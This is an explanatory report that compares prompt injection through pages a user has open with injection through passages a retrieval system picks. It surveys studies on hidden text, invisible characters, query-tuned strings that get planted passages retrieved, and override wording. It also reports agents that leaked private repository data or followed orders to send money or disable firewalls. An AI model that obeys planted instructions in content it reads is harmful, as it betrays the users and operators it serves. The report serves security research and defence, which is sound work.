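# Prompt injection through retrieved passages and through pages the user has open

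## What separates an injection on an open page from one in a retrieved passage?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model, such as a chatbot, search assistant or AI browser. It uses text to make the model follow instructions that neither the user nor the company operating the product gave. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it reads before answering is its *context*. In most products, the context combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any outside material the software has fetched for the task, such as a web page or an email.

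David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter's software uses a model to check whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that orders the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's software and only had to write a document that it would read.

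The harm from an injection depends on what the software can do. If it only writes summaries, the victim gets a bad summary. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of instructions planted on the web, points out that assistants that also open pages and use tools can take unwanted actions or expose private information.

### Three carriers

The oldest route for prompt injection is the chatbot's input box. In *direct prompt injection*, someone types instructions there to override the operator's, perhaps to make the model reveal the operator's confidential instructions. The attacker and the user are normally the same person.

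Some browsers have an assistant that reads the page on the screen, and that page can carry the instructions too. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes an attack on Perplexity's rival browser, Comet, in which a user opens a page and clicks a button to summarise it. The planted text enters the context along with the rest of the page. The user chose the page but did not write the instruction, and may not know it is there. This report calls such an attack *open-page injection*, and extends the term to any source that the user names in the request, such as a link or "my latest email".

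In the remaining case, the user supplies only a question. The system searches a collection, such as the web, a company's files or a mailbox, and adds the passages that seem relevant to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If one of those passages contains planted text and comes from a source the user has not opened, this is *retrieved-passage injection*. The user may see the source cited in the answer or see no trace of it.

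Research on planted text has made this distinction from the start. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a test assistant with a Search tool, which answered queries from outside content, and a View tool, which read the website the user had open.

Injections on open pages and in retrieved passages are both usually called *indirect prompt injection*, meaning injection through outside content that the system reads while doing a task. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, uses "direct" only for the user's own input, including input that misdirects the model by accident, and classifies websites and files as "indirect" sources. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a hostile user at the ordinary interface and an attacker who leaves instructions in data that the system later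 retrieves or observes. Brave also classifies its open-page attack as indirect injection.

The meaning of "direct" varies between papers, though. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which tests shopping agents, uses it for hostile text that an attacker places in the agent's main input, replacing or adding to the request of the user, who is the victim. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) complain that many tests of indirect injection guarantee that the planted text arrives, much as if somebody had typed it. These tests put the text in the latest email and have the user ask about the latest email. In this report's terms, they are open-page tests, even where the papers present them as evidence about retrieval.

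Some cases fall between the two. A user may copy a paragraph containing planted text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot. An agent may run a search, follow a result and read the whole page without showing it to anyone. This second case is closer to retrieved-passage injection because the system chose the source, but the model gets a full page instead of an extract.

### What the user could have seen

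Whether the user has the source on the screen doesn't determine whether the planted text would be visible there. An open page may contain hidden instructions, and a retrieved passage may contain instructions that would be plainly visible in its source. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Planted text is visible when the source is displayed | Planted text is invisible when the source is displayed |
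|---|---|---|
| **The user has the source on the screen** | A cook asks a browser assistant to summarise a recipe page. A comment under the recipe, in ordinary type, contains an order to recommend one brand of pan. | A recruiter opens a CV and asks the assistant to assess it. A line in white letters on the white background contains an order to rate the candidate highly. |
| **The user never sees the source** | A traveller asks for a quiet hotel. The system picks a passage from a guest review, and the review contains a plainly printed order to praise that hotel. | An employee asks the company assistant how to pay a supplier. The system picks a passage from a document with an order in invisible type to give a different account number. |

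People tend to forget the top right cell. Web pages often contain material that users can't see, such as comments in the code, text in the background colour and text of zero size. An assistant that receives the page's code can receive all of it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts injections along nine dimensions. Its example of a hidden instruction is a comment in a page's code, in a task where the user has only asked for a summary of the page.

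Their definition of "hidden" depends on what a particular view of the source displays, including through any assistive technology, and not on whether a given reader notices it. Small print halfway down a long page therefore counts as visible, as does a string of letters and digits that encodes an instruction, even though hardly anyone could read it.

Real attacks support this. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues labelled six publicly documented attacks and classed five as visible, though they chose the six for variety, so the proportion is no guide to the share of hidden text on the live web. In one of the five, the attacker planted text in an issue, a public report of a software problem, in a public GitHub repository. Anybody could have read the text, but it looked like an ordinary issue that needed fixing. When the user asked an agent to deal with it, the agent copied information from private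 repositories into the public one. In the one hidden case, the attacker put invisible characters into a copy of an instruction file for an AI assistant. The original file came from a curated collection that users had reason to trust.

In the bottom row of the table, where the injection is in a retrieved passage, it makes no difference to the user when they ask whether the text is visible or hidden, because they don't have the page open. It matters later to anyone who follows the citation, and it matters to the people who run the site. A hotel's competitor may well spot a strange sentence in a review, but nobody will spot one in invisible type without looking at the code.

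### The shared root cause

Open-page and retrieved-passage injection work for the same reason, which the NCSC piece explains by comparing them to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A badly written website inserts the text a visitor types into a form directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it, and may be able to extract or alter everything stored there. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program fixes the command in advance and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as part of a command.

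David C warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. Security staff who treat prompt injection as another kind of SQL injection will expect a similar fix, but language models have nowhere to apply one. A database engine handles commands and data differently, while a model only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) similarly write that the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message reach the model as a single stream, and that nothing in the running system separates trusted instructions from untrusted content.

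Developers can put tags around outside text, train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, or run a detector over incoming material. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable" and so recommends limiting how often attacks succeed and how much harm they can do.

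This is an argument from how the models work, and David C hedges it, saying there is "a good chance" that no full cure will come. It gives no success rate and does not imply that models follow every planted instruction. Once a sentence is in the context, it is part of the same stream whether it came from an open page or from a search, so the shared root cause gives no reason to expect a model to follow one more readily than the other. Any difference would have to come from something else, such as the wording, the material around the planted text, the labels that the software attaches, or the model's training.

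### What the first studies tested

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied typed injection against GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They took 35 prompts for small applications from OpenAI's page of examples and added hostile input of the kind a user might type. They tried to make the model print a sentence of the attacker's choosing, which they called goal hijacking, or reveal the application's own instructions, which they called prompt leaking. They reported a 23.6 percent success rate for prompt leaking. Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6 percent of the time on the newest of the five model versions tested and 13.8 percent of the time on the weakest.

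Those models are long out of date, and the percentages don't apply to current ones, but the design is still instructive. Perez and Ribeiro put the hostile text in the context in every trial, so they measured how often the model followed the text once it was there.

Greshake and colleagues argued that a stranger could affect other people's systems, without having access to them, by placing instructions in data the systems were likely to retrieve. One of the paper's key messages is that "retrieval unlocks new doors for prompt injections", because some products of the time filtered what users typed but not what came in from outside. They suggested that attackers could use search engine optimisation to rank their pages highly, so that a model would be more likely to retrieve them.

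That message is easy to misread as a finding about search because Greshake and colleagues use "retrieval" broadly. They include both pages that a search query brings up and the sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the assistant Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. Their tests on Bing Chat used the sidebar. They wrote instructions into comments in the code of web pages stored on their own computers, opened those pages and started chatting. They had good reason to avoid testing through the search engine, which would have meant publishing live attacks where other people's assistants might find them. The best-known early demonstration on a real product was therefore open-page injection with hidden text, the top right cell of the table.

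Their observation about filters also doesn't show whether an injection works better in a retrieved passage than on an open page. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the model's restrictions, but such prompts worked when they came in indirectly. This is some evidence that, on one product in 2023, planted text could get past a check that stopped typed text.

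Greshake and colleagues did include search in the test assistant they built. In one demonstration, a user asks about Albert Einstein, and the assistant fetches a Wikipedia page with an instruction in a comment hidden from ordinary visitors. The instruction leads the model to run another search, which retrieves a longer set of instructions. However, the assistant's tools returned material the researchers had prepared and ignored unrelated queries, so the planted page never had to compete with other pages for a place in the context. The researchers reported what the attacks did but gave no success rates, and they left for later work how often a user's request would trigger an injection.

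### What "more effective" could mean

Ahmed and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with the conclusion that indirect injection is "systematically more dangerous" than direct injection, because a single document can affect any number of users. This compares planted text with typed text, and it applies both to a document in a search collection and to a popular web page that thousands of readers ask their browsers to summarise. Comparing retrieved passages with open pages requires separating the different things "more effective" can mean.

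Injections on open pages and in retrieved passages differ in their *reach rate*, the share of queries for which the planted text enters the model's context. For queries about an open page, the rate should be close to 100 percent, falling short only where the software strips out hidden text or cuts off a long page. For a retrieved passage, it can be almost anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Chang, Bao and colleagues found that planted text with no special preparation never came up for natural queries in 11 standard test collections, while text they had built to suit the search system came up nearly every time.

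Is it followed? The *compliance rate* is the share of cases in which the model follows planted text that is already in its context. Perez and Ribeiro measured this for typed text. Multiplying the two gives the *end-to-end success rate*, the share of all queries for which planted text both arrives and takes effect:

end-to-end success rate = reach rate × compliance rate

Open-page and retrieved injections can rank differently by compliance rate, end-to-end success rate and number of people affected. Suppose, hypothetically, that text planted on an open page always reaches the model, which follows it in 20 percent of cases. Text planted in a retrieved passage reaches the model for only 5 percent of queries, but the model follows it in 40 percent of those. The retrieved passage has twice the compliance rate, yet it succeeds for 2 percent of all queries, compared with 20 percent for the open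 page. If 1,000 people ask about the open page and 100,000 people each send the search system one query, the open-page injection affects 200 people and the retrieved one affects 2,000. A claim that injection through retrieval is "more effective" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the measure.

Whether anyone notices the injection is not part of the formula, but it affects whether the victim acts on a false answer and how long the planted text stays in place. A user with the page open can compare the answer with what is on the screen, though this won't reveal hidden text. A user who gets an answer from retrieved passages has only the answer and perhaps some citations, and would have to open the sources to find out more.

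## How does text on a page nobody opens reach the model, and how often?

The software copies an open page directly into the model's context. Text on an unopened page gets there only if a search system has already collected the page and stored it in pieces. When somebody asks a question, the system must then pick the piece containing that text from thousands or millions of others. Planted text can fail to reach the model at several points in this process.

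### From page to stored passage

*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, the three toolkits that online developer communities recommended most often for building such systems, and derived a common sequence of steps from them. The invented hotel review from the earlier table can illustrate these steps. Suppose the review praises the quiet rooms before its injected instruction, and is one of forty on a page that also has a description of the rooms, a price list and photographs.

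First, the system needs a copy of the page. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, can fetch it from the web. In a company, an employee might upload the document, or software might copy a whole mailbox. The text stays the same at this step.

The next step is text extraction. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) tested the scrapers in plugins that add a customer service chatbot to a website. These scrapers mostly stripped away the page's structure and kept all of its visible text. Photographs, layout and comments hidden in the page's code disappear. White text on a white background may well survive, because an extractor that discards styling can't tell what colour the text was. The planted review also survives, but it loses the box with the guest's name and star rating, which told human readers that a guest had written it.

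The system then cuts the text into passages, because a whole page would bring too much irrelevant material into the context. De Stefano and colleagues give a default length of 1,000 characters, with an overlap of 200 characters between neighbouring passages. At those settings, a page of 9,000 characters becomes about eleven passages. The overlap helps keep answers from being split in two, and it protects planted text in the same way. A short instruction that falls on a boundary should still be whole in one of the two passages. But a cut can separate planted text from the context that shows where it came from. The heading "Guest reviews" may end up in one passage and the planted review in the next, where it reads like any other statement about the hotel.

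An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The openly available models in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang and colleagues, produce between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text. An embedding leaves out much of the detail in a passage and mostly captures what it is about. Many embedding models also combine the words in a way that makes their order matter little.

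However, the system uses the embedding only to find the passage. The database stores the original text next to the embedding, and the answering model reads that text with the injected instruction intact. If the hotel deletes the review, the stored copy can still turn up in answers until the system scrapes the page again.

### From question to context

When a traveller asks for a quiet hotel, the system runs the question through the same embedding model and looks for the passages whose lists of numbers are most similar to the question's. Some systems rewrite the question first. The email assistants that Chang and colleagues tested often did this, and the rewritten question was sometimes very different from what the user had typed.

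The usual measure of similarity is *cosine similarity*. For two lists of numbers u and v, it is

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the first number in u times the first in v, plus the second times the second, and so on. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. Dividing u · v by |u||v| gives a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if u and v point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles.

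Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the traveller's question had the embedding (1, 0). The planted review, with the embedding (5, 4), would score (1 × 5 + 0 × 4) / (1 × √41) = 5 / 6.40 = 0.78. The same calculation gives the other scores in this invented example.

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: a guest describes a silent night at another hotel | (2, 1) | 0.89 |
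| Planted, on topic: the review of the quiet rooms, with the order in it | (5, 4) | 0.78 |
| Clean: a third hotel describes its rooms facing away from the road | (9, 8) | 0.75 |
| Planted, off topic: the order by itself, on a page of its own | (1, 10) | 0.10 |

The system keeps the best two passages. If the attacker has published only the order, it scores 0.10, so the system keeps the two clean passages and the model never receives the order. If the attacker has put the order in the review, the review scores 0.78 and takes second place. It displaces the clean passage that scored 0.75, so the traveller also loses the information in that passage. The attacker only had to beat 0.75, the score of the second-best clean passage, so even a million more passages with lower scores would have made no difference.

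Real systems keep more than two passages. De Stefano and colleagues list a default of six. Some systems instead use an older kind of search, such as BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. Others combine the two kinds.

Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Reranking is slower but more accurate than comparing embeddings, so the system reranks only the top passages from the first search. It then discards any that fall below a cut-off. The step is optional in the toolkits.

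Finally, the software assembles the context. By default, it copies all the remaining passages and the user's question into a single template. De Stefano and colleagues describe alternatives, such as having the model answer from each passage separately and then merging the answers. The passages keep their wording but can end up no longer labeled as outside material. Software that calls a chat model labels each piece of text with a role, for example "system" for the operator's instructions and "tool" for material from outside. Kaya and colleagues found that seven of the 17 plugins they studied put retrieved text under the system role, which gives a stranger's review the same label as the operator's instructions.

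### Who can write into a collection

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into a search collection. An attacker can also put text in a user's mailbox by sending an email. De Stefano and colleagues describe an attacker who emails a user to say that one of the user's contacts has a new address. When the user later asks Google's assistant Gemini for the contact's address, Gemini gives the attacker's address. Suppliers, applicants and customers write many of the documents in a company's shared files, so those files are less safe than they look.

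Kaya and colleagues measured this in 17 chatbot plugins for small websites, which ran on more than 10,000 sites in August 2024. On the researchers' own test pages, the scrapers in 15 of the plugins collected third-party text, such as customer reviews, along with the site owner's text. In 13 of those 15, the administrator's dashboard doesn't show which stored text the chatbot used for an answer, so an owner who notices a strange reply can't easily trace it to a review. At least one plugin can also copy the page a visitor is viewing directly into the chatbot's context, which exposes that chatbot to open-page injection too.

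To see whether this happened on real sites, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 accepted customer reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on their product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, which is about a third of the chatbots asked and 13 percent of the full sample.

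The true share in this sample may be higher, because the researchers put at most five questions to each chatbot and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. But the sample covers only one plugin and one type of site, and the questions were about the reviews themselves, which is the best way to retrieve one. The result shows that strangers' text was in those collections and could reach the model, but not how often it would when a shopper asks about delivery times.

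### Orders that have nothing to do with the question

Chang and colleagues tested 11 collections, covering subjects from finance to medicine and containing from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each collection they took 100 queries, planted one document per query, and checked whether it came up in the top five results. The unprepared text never did. It was an order to give the same one-word answer to any question, and it didn't mention the subject of the query, much like the off-topic passage in the example, which scored 0.10.

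The researchers then added a short string of tokens tuned to the query. With five to ten such tokens, the search returned the planted document nearly every time in seven of the collections. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, about 15 tokens typically brought the rate above 80 percent and sometimes to 90. A cruder way of matching the text to the query reached only about 20 percent on ArguAna. Tuning cost 21 US cents per query with two of the commercial embedding models.

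The paper presents these results as covering 11 collections and eight embedding models, but it did not test every combination. Chang and colleagues tested one model on all 11 collections and compared the eight models on only one collection, a set of financial questions. Tuning worked nearly every time with all eight, including the largest and the commercial ones, so there is no sign that a better embedding model is safer. It is unknown whether the harder collections would be equally vulnerable with every model.

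Their attacker also knows roughly what users will ask and can try out texts on the embedding model that the target system uses. A rough idea of the queries is enough, since rewording them lowered the rate by less than 10 percent on most collections. Without access to the embedding model, results varied a lot. Text tuned on a small model from the Qwen family came up only 10 percent of the time when the search system used OpenAI's model, whereas text tuned on OpenAI's model came up 74 percent of the time on average across the models tested. "Nearly always" therefore applies to an attacker who knows the embedding model or guesses it well. Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or systems that combine embeddings with word matching, and they note that either might weaken the attack.

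Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to the score a planted document has to beat. To enter the top five, it has to score higher than the fifth-best clean document, as the planted review in the example had to beat 0.75. They call that clean document's score the *competition level* and compared it between successful and failed attacks. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, it averaged about 0.64, and the tuned text never failed. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

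The number of documents showed no such relationship. Tuned text did about as well in FEVER, a fact-checking collection of 5.4 million documents, as in NFCorpus, which has 36,000. This makes sense because documents that don't answer the question score too low to outrank the planted one. A bigger collection makes the attack harder only if it also contains more good answers. Eleven collections are too few to rule out any effect of size, and the largest, MS MARCO, was one of the hardest to attack. But the comparison within MS MARCO holds size constant, and successful attacks there still faced less competition than failed ones. If this is right, questions that few documents answer well are the most exposed. Planting text would be easier for a query about an obscure product fault than for one about a famous holiday resort.

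Chang and colleagues also tested the tuned text on a real mailbox from the Enron emails, which became public after the energy company collapsed. They planted one email at a time and had an assistant answer ten questions about subjects that many genuine emails also covered. The planted email was in the top five search results almost every time, even though the assistant reworded the questions. The assistant's behavior after reading it varied widely with the task and the model.

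### Orders on a page that already ranks

An attacker who writes on a relevant page may not need to tune the text for the search model. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) took the passage that a search model had ranked first for a question, inserted one random sentence at the start or end, and ranked the altered passage against the whole of MS MARCO. Across five embedding models, it came in the top five in 33 to 66 percent of cases with the sentence at the start, and in 54 to 84 percent with it at the end. Four rerankers, each choosing among 100 candidates, put it in the top five in 42 to 74 percent of cases with the sentence at the start, and in 88 to 97 percent with it at the end.

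The inserted sentences were unrelated statements, not instructions, but they show how much unrelated text a relevant passage can contain and still rank highly. Adding more did lower the ranking, and with two random sentences at the start, the range for the embedding models fell to 16 to 39 percent. An attacker also doesn't need to find a highly ranked page to add text to. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a passage of about 100 words to answer each question, then put a random sentence at the start. These passages ranked in the top five in 38 to 73 percent of cases.

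Planted text was never retrieved in one study and often retrieved in the other. These findings are compatible because Chang and colleagues gave the search system an instruction on its own, while Tamber and Lin surrounded the inserted sentence with a good answer to the question. A review, forum post or product description already provides an attacker with that kind of surrounding text.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, followed such text through a complete system. Their attacker is a seller who edits a product listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. Earlier studies of these attacks had put the edited listing directly into the model's context, and some reported success rates of around 80 percent. Yin, Wang and colleagues suspected that the edit might make the listing harder for the system to find.

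The researchers used product searches from Amazon, with 200 queries for each of two search methods, BM25 and embeddings. Search passes ten listings to a reranker, the reranker passes its top five to the answering model, and the answering model recommends three. Both the reranker and the answering model are Qwen3-8B, a small language model. For each query, the researchers took the listing that the reranker had placed tenth before any attack and edited it in seven ways. One edit was a plain override, a standard instruction to ignore the task and obey the attacker. For three others, a language model wrote and refined the text. The last three used gradients, which show how each token affects the model's output. An attacker can calculate them only with full access to the model.

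In one condition, the edited listing kept its place in the search results regardless of the edit. In the other, the search ran again on the edited text. The table gives percentages of edited listings, averaged over the two search methods.

| Attack | In the top ten after search | Among the five passed to the answering model | Recommended | Recommended if search is assumed to find the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
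| Plain override | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE-Review (written by a model) | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| CORE-Reason (written by a model) | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP (written by a model) | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| SRP (gradient-based) | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF (gradient-based) | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS (gradient-based) | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On average, 79.9 percent of the edited listings were still in the top ten after search. The plain override did worst, at 59.3 percent, because its standard text dilutes the part of the listing that matches the query. In this report, the reach rate is the percentage of edited listings that were among the five passed to the answering model. For the plain override, it was 20.5 percent. It was more than three times as high, at 69.3 percent, when the researchers assumed that search would find the listing.

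CORE-Reason, by contrast, did slightly better when the search ran again. Its text repeats the user's query several times, which raises the listing's similarity score. An edit can therefore help or harm a listing in search, depending on whether the added words match the query.

The reranker is a language model too, so it can follow planted text before the answering model has seen any of it. In a separate test with the search results held fixed, adding the reranker raised the average success rate of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five listings instead of all ten then lowered it by 4.6 points. The drop was largest for TAP, at 17 points, because the reranker often ranked TAP's listings between sixth and tenth.

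Moving an edited listing from sixth to tenth place in the input made the reranker more likely to promote it into its top three, but made the answering model less likely to recommend it.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overstated these attacks. Their results support this for listings that started in tenth place, where the average success rate over the seven attacks fell from 30.0 to 22.7 percent when the search ran again. The support is weaker for listings that started in sixth place, which the appendix covers. After editing, 88.5 percent of those listings stayed in the top ten, and the average success rate was about 33 percent whether or not the search ran again. The protection that search gives the user seems to depend on how close the page was to the cut-off before the attacker edited it.

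The paper's statement that gradient-based attacks "collapse below 2%" also needs some care. One of the three averaged 2.0 percent, and 2.5 percent with BM25. None of the three had exceeded 2.5 percent even when search was assumed to find the listing, so the search stage explains little of their low success rate in this system.

The recommendations column is a weak measure of whether the answering model obeyed the injected text, because the model picks three listings out of five, and a random listing would be picked 60 percent of the time. With the plain override, 72 percent of the listings that reached the top five were recommended (14.8 out of 20.5), only somewhat above chance. Most of the attack's success therefore came from getting the listing into the top five.

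These results come from one shopping dataset and one model, which the researchers chose partly because earlier work had found it easy to attack. Each listing had only a title and some bullet points. Real shops also rank by sales and customer ratings, which a seller can't change by editing the text.

### How much of the success comes from being found

Tuned text may do better because the search system retrieves it more often, or because it influences the model more often once retrieved. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried to separate these two effects. The study uses 921 factual questions and 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Each question has one planted passage, and the search system retrieves ten passages. The planted passages contain false answers but no instructions, so they test whether a model accepts a false claim rather than whether it follows an instruction.

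Each false passage had two versions. The plain one stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia, with nothing added to help it in search, but it was on topic and came up for about 61.5 percent of the questions. The tuned version gave the same wrong answer but matched the question more closely and claimed that sources with the right answer were out of date. It came up for almost every question.

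The plain passage came up for 61.5 percent of the questions, and when it did, the model in an ordinary RAG system gave the false answer 52.1 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 32 percent, close to the 32.8 percent that Korn measured over all the questions. The tuned passage succeeded for 83.0 percent. If it had come up every time but been no more persuasive than the plain one, it would have succeeded for only about 52 percent. So roughly 20 of the extra 50 points come from the passage coming up more often, and the other 30 from its being more persuasive.

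Korn's own, more careful calculation compares the two versions only on questions where both were retrieved. The difference on those questions is the *content effect*, and the rest of the gap is the *retrieval effect*. Of the 50.2-point gap, 32.2 points are content and 18.0 are retrieval.

The split between retrieval and content is different in systems that search differently. In one that lets the model run as many searches as it likes, retrieval accounted for only 4.3 points of the 34.5-point gap. Another system gives the model access to whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages per question. The plain passage was among them 94.5 percent of the time, so tuning it for search gained the attacker almost nothing, and nearly all of the 8.4-point gap came from content. In a fourth system, a separate model reads each passage and the models then debate the answer. Its 17.7-point gap came entirely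 from retrieval, but this result is hard to interpret because Korn's version of the system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4 percent of the questions even without an attack.

*Architecture Matters* is a single-author preprint, and Korn describes the split as observational. The content effect covers only questions for which the plain passage was retrieved without help, and these may differ from the rest. Korn also kept only questions for which a correct passage was in the top ten, so the false passage always had a correct one to compete with, which won't be true of every question.

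In an earlier study, from 2024, De Stefano and colleagues had already found that a high rank doesn't guarantee success. They tested other researchers' methods for pushing documents up the search results on complete question-answering systems. Most of the attacks produced the attacker's answer about 40 percent of the time, or up to 60 percent when the researchers also counted replies that gave both the right answer and the false one. Their default model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

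In the same study, an attacker who planted two or more untuned documents did about as well as one who used tuned ones. The untuned documents contained only the attacker's false information, so they were already on topic, like the plain passages in Korn's later work. Changing the system's settings, such as the length or number of retrieved passages, gave little protection, and the combination that blocked the most attacks also badly damaged the system's ordinary answers. Attacks were less effective when several documents contained the correct information instead of one. Chang and colleagues later found that strong competition from relevant documents had a similar effect.

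## Once the model reads it, is a retrieved passage obeyed more often than an open page?

No published study appears to have directly compared how often models obey retrieved passages and open pages. A fair test would show one model the same planted text once on a page the user has open and once in a passage that a search system picked, with the same user request and definition of success. Some researchers have compared other carriers, such as emails and files, and others have tested web pages or search results alone. Their results don't show whether models obey retrieved passages more or less often than open pages.

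Two studies found very different compliance rates for web pages and retrieved passages, but they used different instructions, models and tasks, so the gap doesn't show that retrieval makes models more likely to obey. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, models followed instructions from real websites in 3.9 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When Chang and colleagues planted an order among the passages retrieved for a question, many models followed it almost every time. Site owners and visitors had written the website instructions, whereas Chang and colleagues wrote theirs to force a one-word answer.

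Differences like these can change the result greatly even when the model stays the same. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,560 tests on an open-source framework for building agents, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Planted instructions only to include a particular string in the answer succeeded in 35.7 percent of runs, compared with 2.5 percent for instructions to take an action, such as sending an email or transferring money.

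The injection's wording also affected how often it worked. When the agent received the material as text, a standard order to ignore the earlier context worked in 0.2 percent of runs, while text pretending the agent had already finished its task worked in 16.6 percent. A study of search results that used the second wording could therefore report a far higher rate than a study of web pages that used the first, even if the source of the text made no difference.

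### The same text in different carriers

Ying and colleagues also varied the carrier, using 16 kinds of content, including web pages, documents, calendar entries and chat messages. They planted the same 35 goals in each, in the same 13 wordings, for 455 runs per carrier. They ran the full set twice, once giving the agent a written imitation of the carrier (the text version) and once giving it text extracted from a real web page, spreadsheet or email they had built (the file version). The tools for sending mail or moving money only recorded what the agent tried to do.

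Attacks in web pages succeeded in 5.1 percent of runs in the text version and 4.4 percent in the file version. For documents, the rates were 5.5 and 7.3 percent. The larger gap, in the file version, is about 13 runs out of 455, so on this model it made little difference whether an attack was in a web page or a document.

Other carriers did stand out. Skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, had rates of 14.3 and 16.0 percent. Text in invisible characters never worked in the text version but worked in 25.5 percent of runs in the file version.

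One of the agent's tools searched a knowledge base, which is the closest this study comes to retrieved-passage injection. Ying and colleagues report only that attacks through this tool succeeded less often than attacks through the tool that loads skills, which succeeded in 15.2 percent of runs. We therefore can't tell whether attacks through knowledge search succeeded more or less often than attacks through the web pages.

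A success rate can also miss weaker effects, since a failed attack may still have changed the answer. Ying and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and judge the outcome. It counted 5.3 percent of runs as full successes and another 7.3 percent as partial ones, in which the planted text affected the agent's behavior without achieving the attacker's whole goal. A second, rule-based judge found 5.6 percent full and 2.0 percent partial successes. Some of the partial cases are harmless, such as an answer that merely quotes the attacker's string.

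In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) compared carriers on five models current in early 2026. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's email, files, chat accounts and web browser, on a real machine with test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker had five goals, including switching off the firewall, forwarding a summary of the inbox to a stranger and sending cryptocurrency. For three of the carriers, the researchers combined each goal with the same ten ways of presenting the order, giving 50 cases per carrier. They counted an attack as a success only if it achieved its goal, and they checked for traces such as sent emails and transaction records.

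The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Model | Email in the monitored inbox | Text file on the machine | Public web post fetched as reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 34 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

Where an injected instruction appears can make a large difference to whether a model follows it. With GLM-5, half of the attacks in the text file succeeded, but none of those in the web post did. The ranking of these sources varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the web post more often than the email, while GPT-5.3-Codex followed the email in a fifth of the cases and the web post in none. Small differences mean little, because Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure random variation and a single case changes a success rate by two percentage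 points.

None of these carriers was a passage that a search system chose from a collection. The agent read the file because the user had asked it to inspect files, and it fetched the web post to use as a tutorial. The low rates for the web post are a reason not to assume that models trust whatever they fetch from the web, but the rates don't show how models would treat the same post if it were one of several search results.

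Zhao and colleagues also tested group chats, where all 15 attacks succeeded with all five models. OpenClaw passed the model other group members' messages under the "user" label and gave material from tools a separate label. Kaya and colleagues had found a similar problem in chatbot plugins that put retrieved text under the operator's label. A high attack success rate in a retrieval product could likewise be due to how its software labels the text.

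*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests models that write compliance documents from technical source material, comparing text planted in a source document with text planted at the end of the prompt. Attacks in the source document succeeded 57.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.2 percent for those in the prompt. The gap appeared in every category of attack. For instance, orders to override the task succeeded 37 percent of the time in the source document and 58 percent in the prompt, while attempts to extract information succeeded 58 percent of the time in the source document and 72 percent in the prompt.

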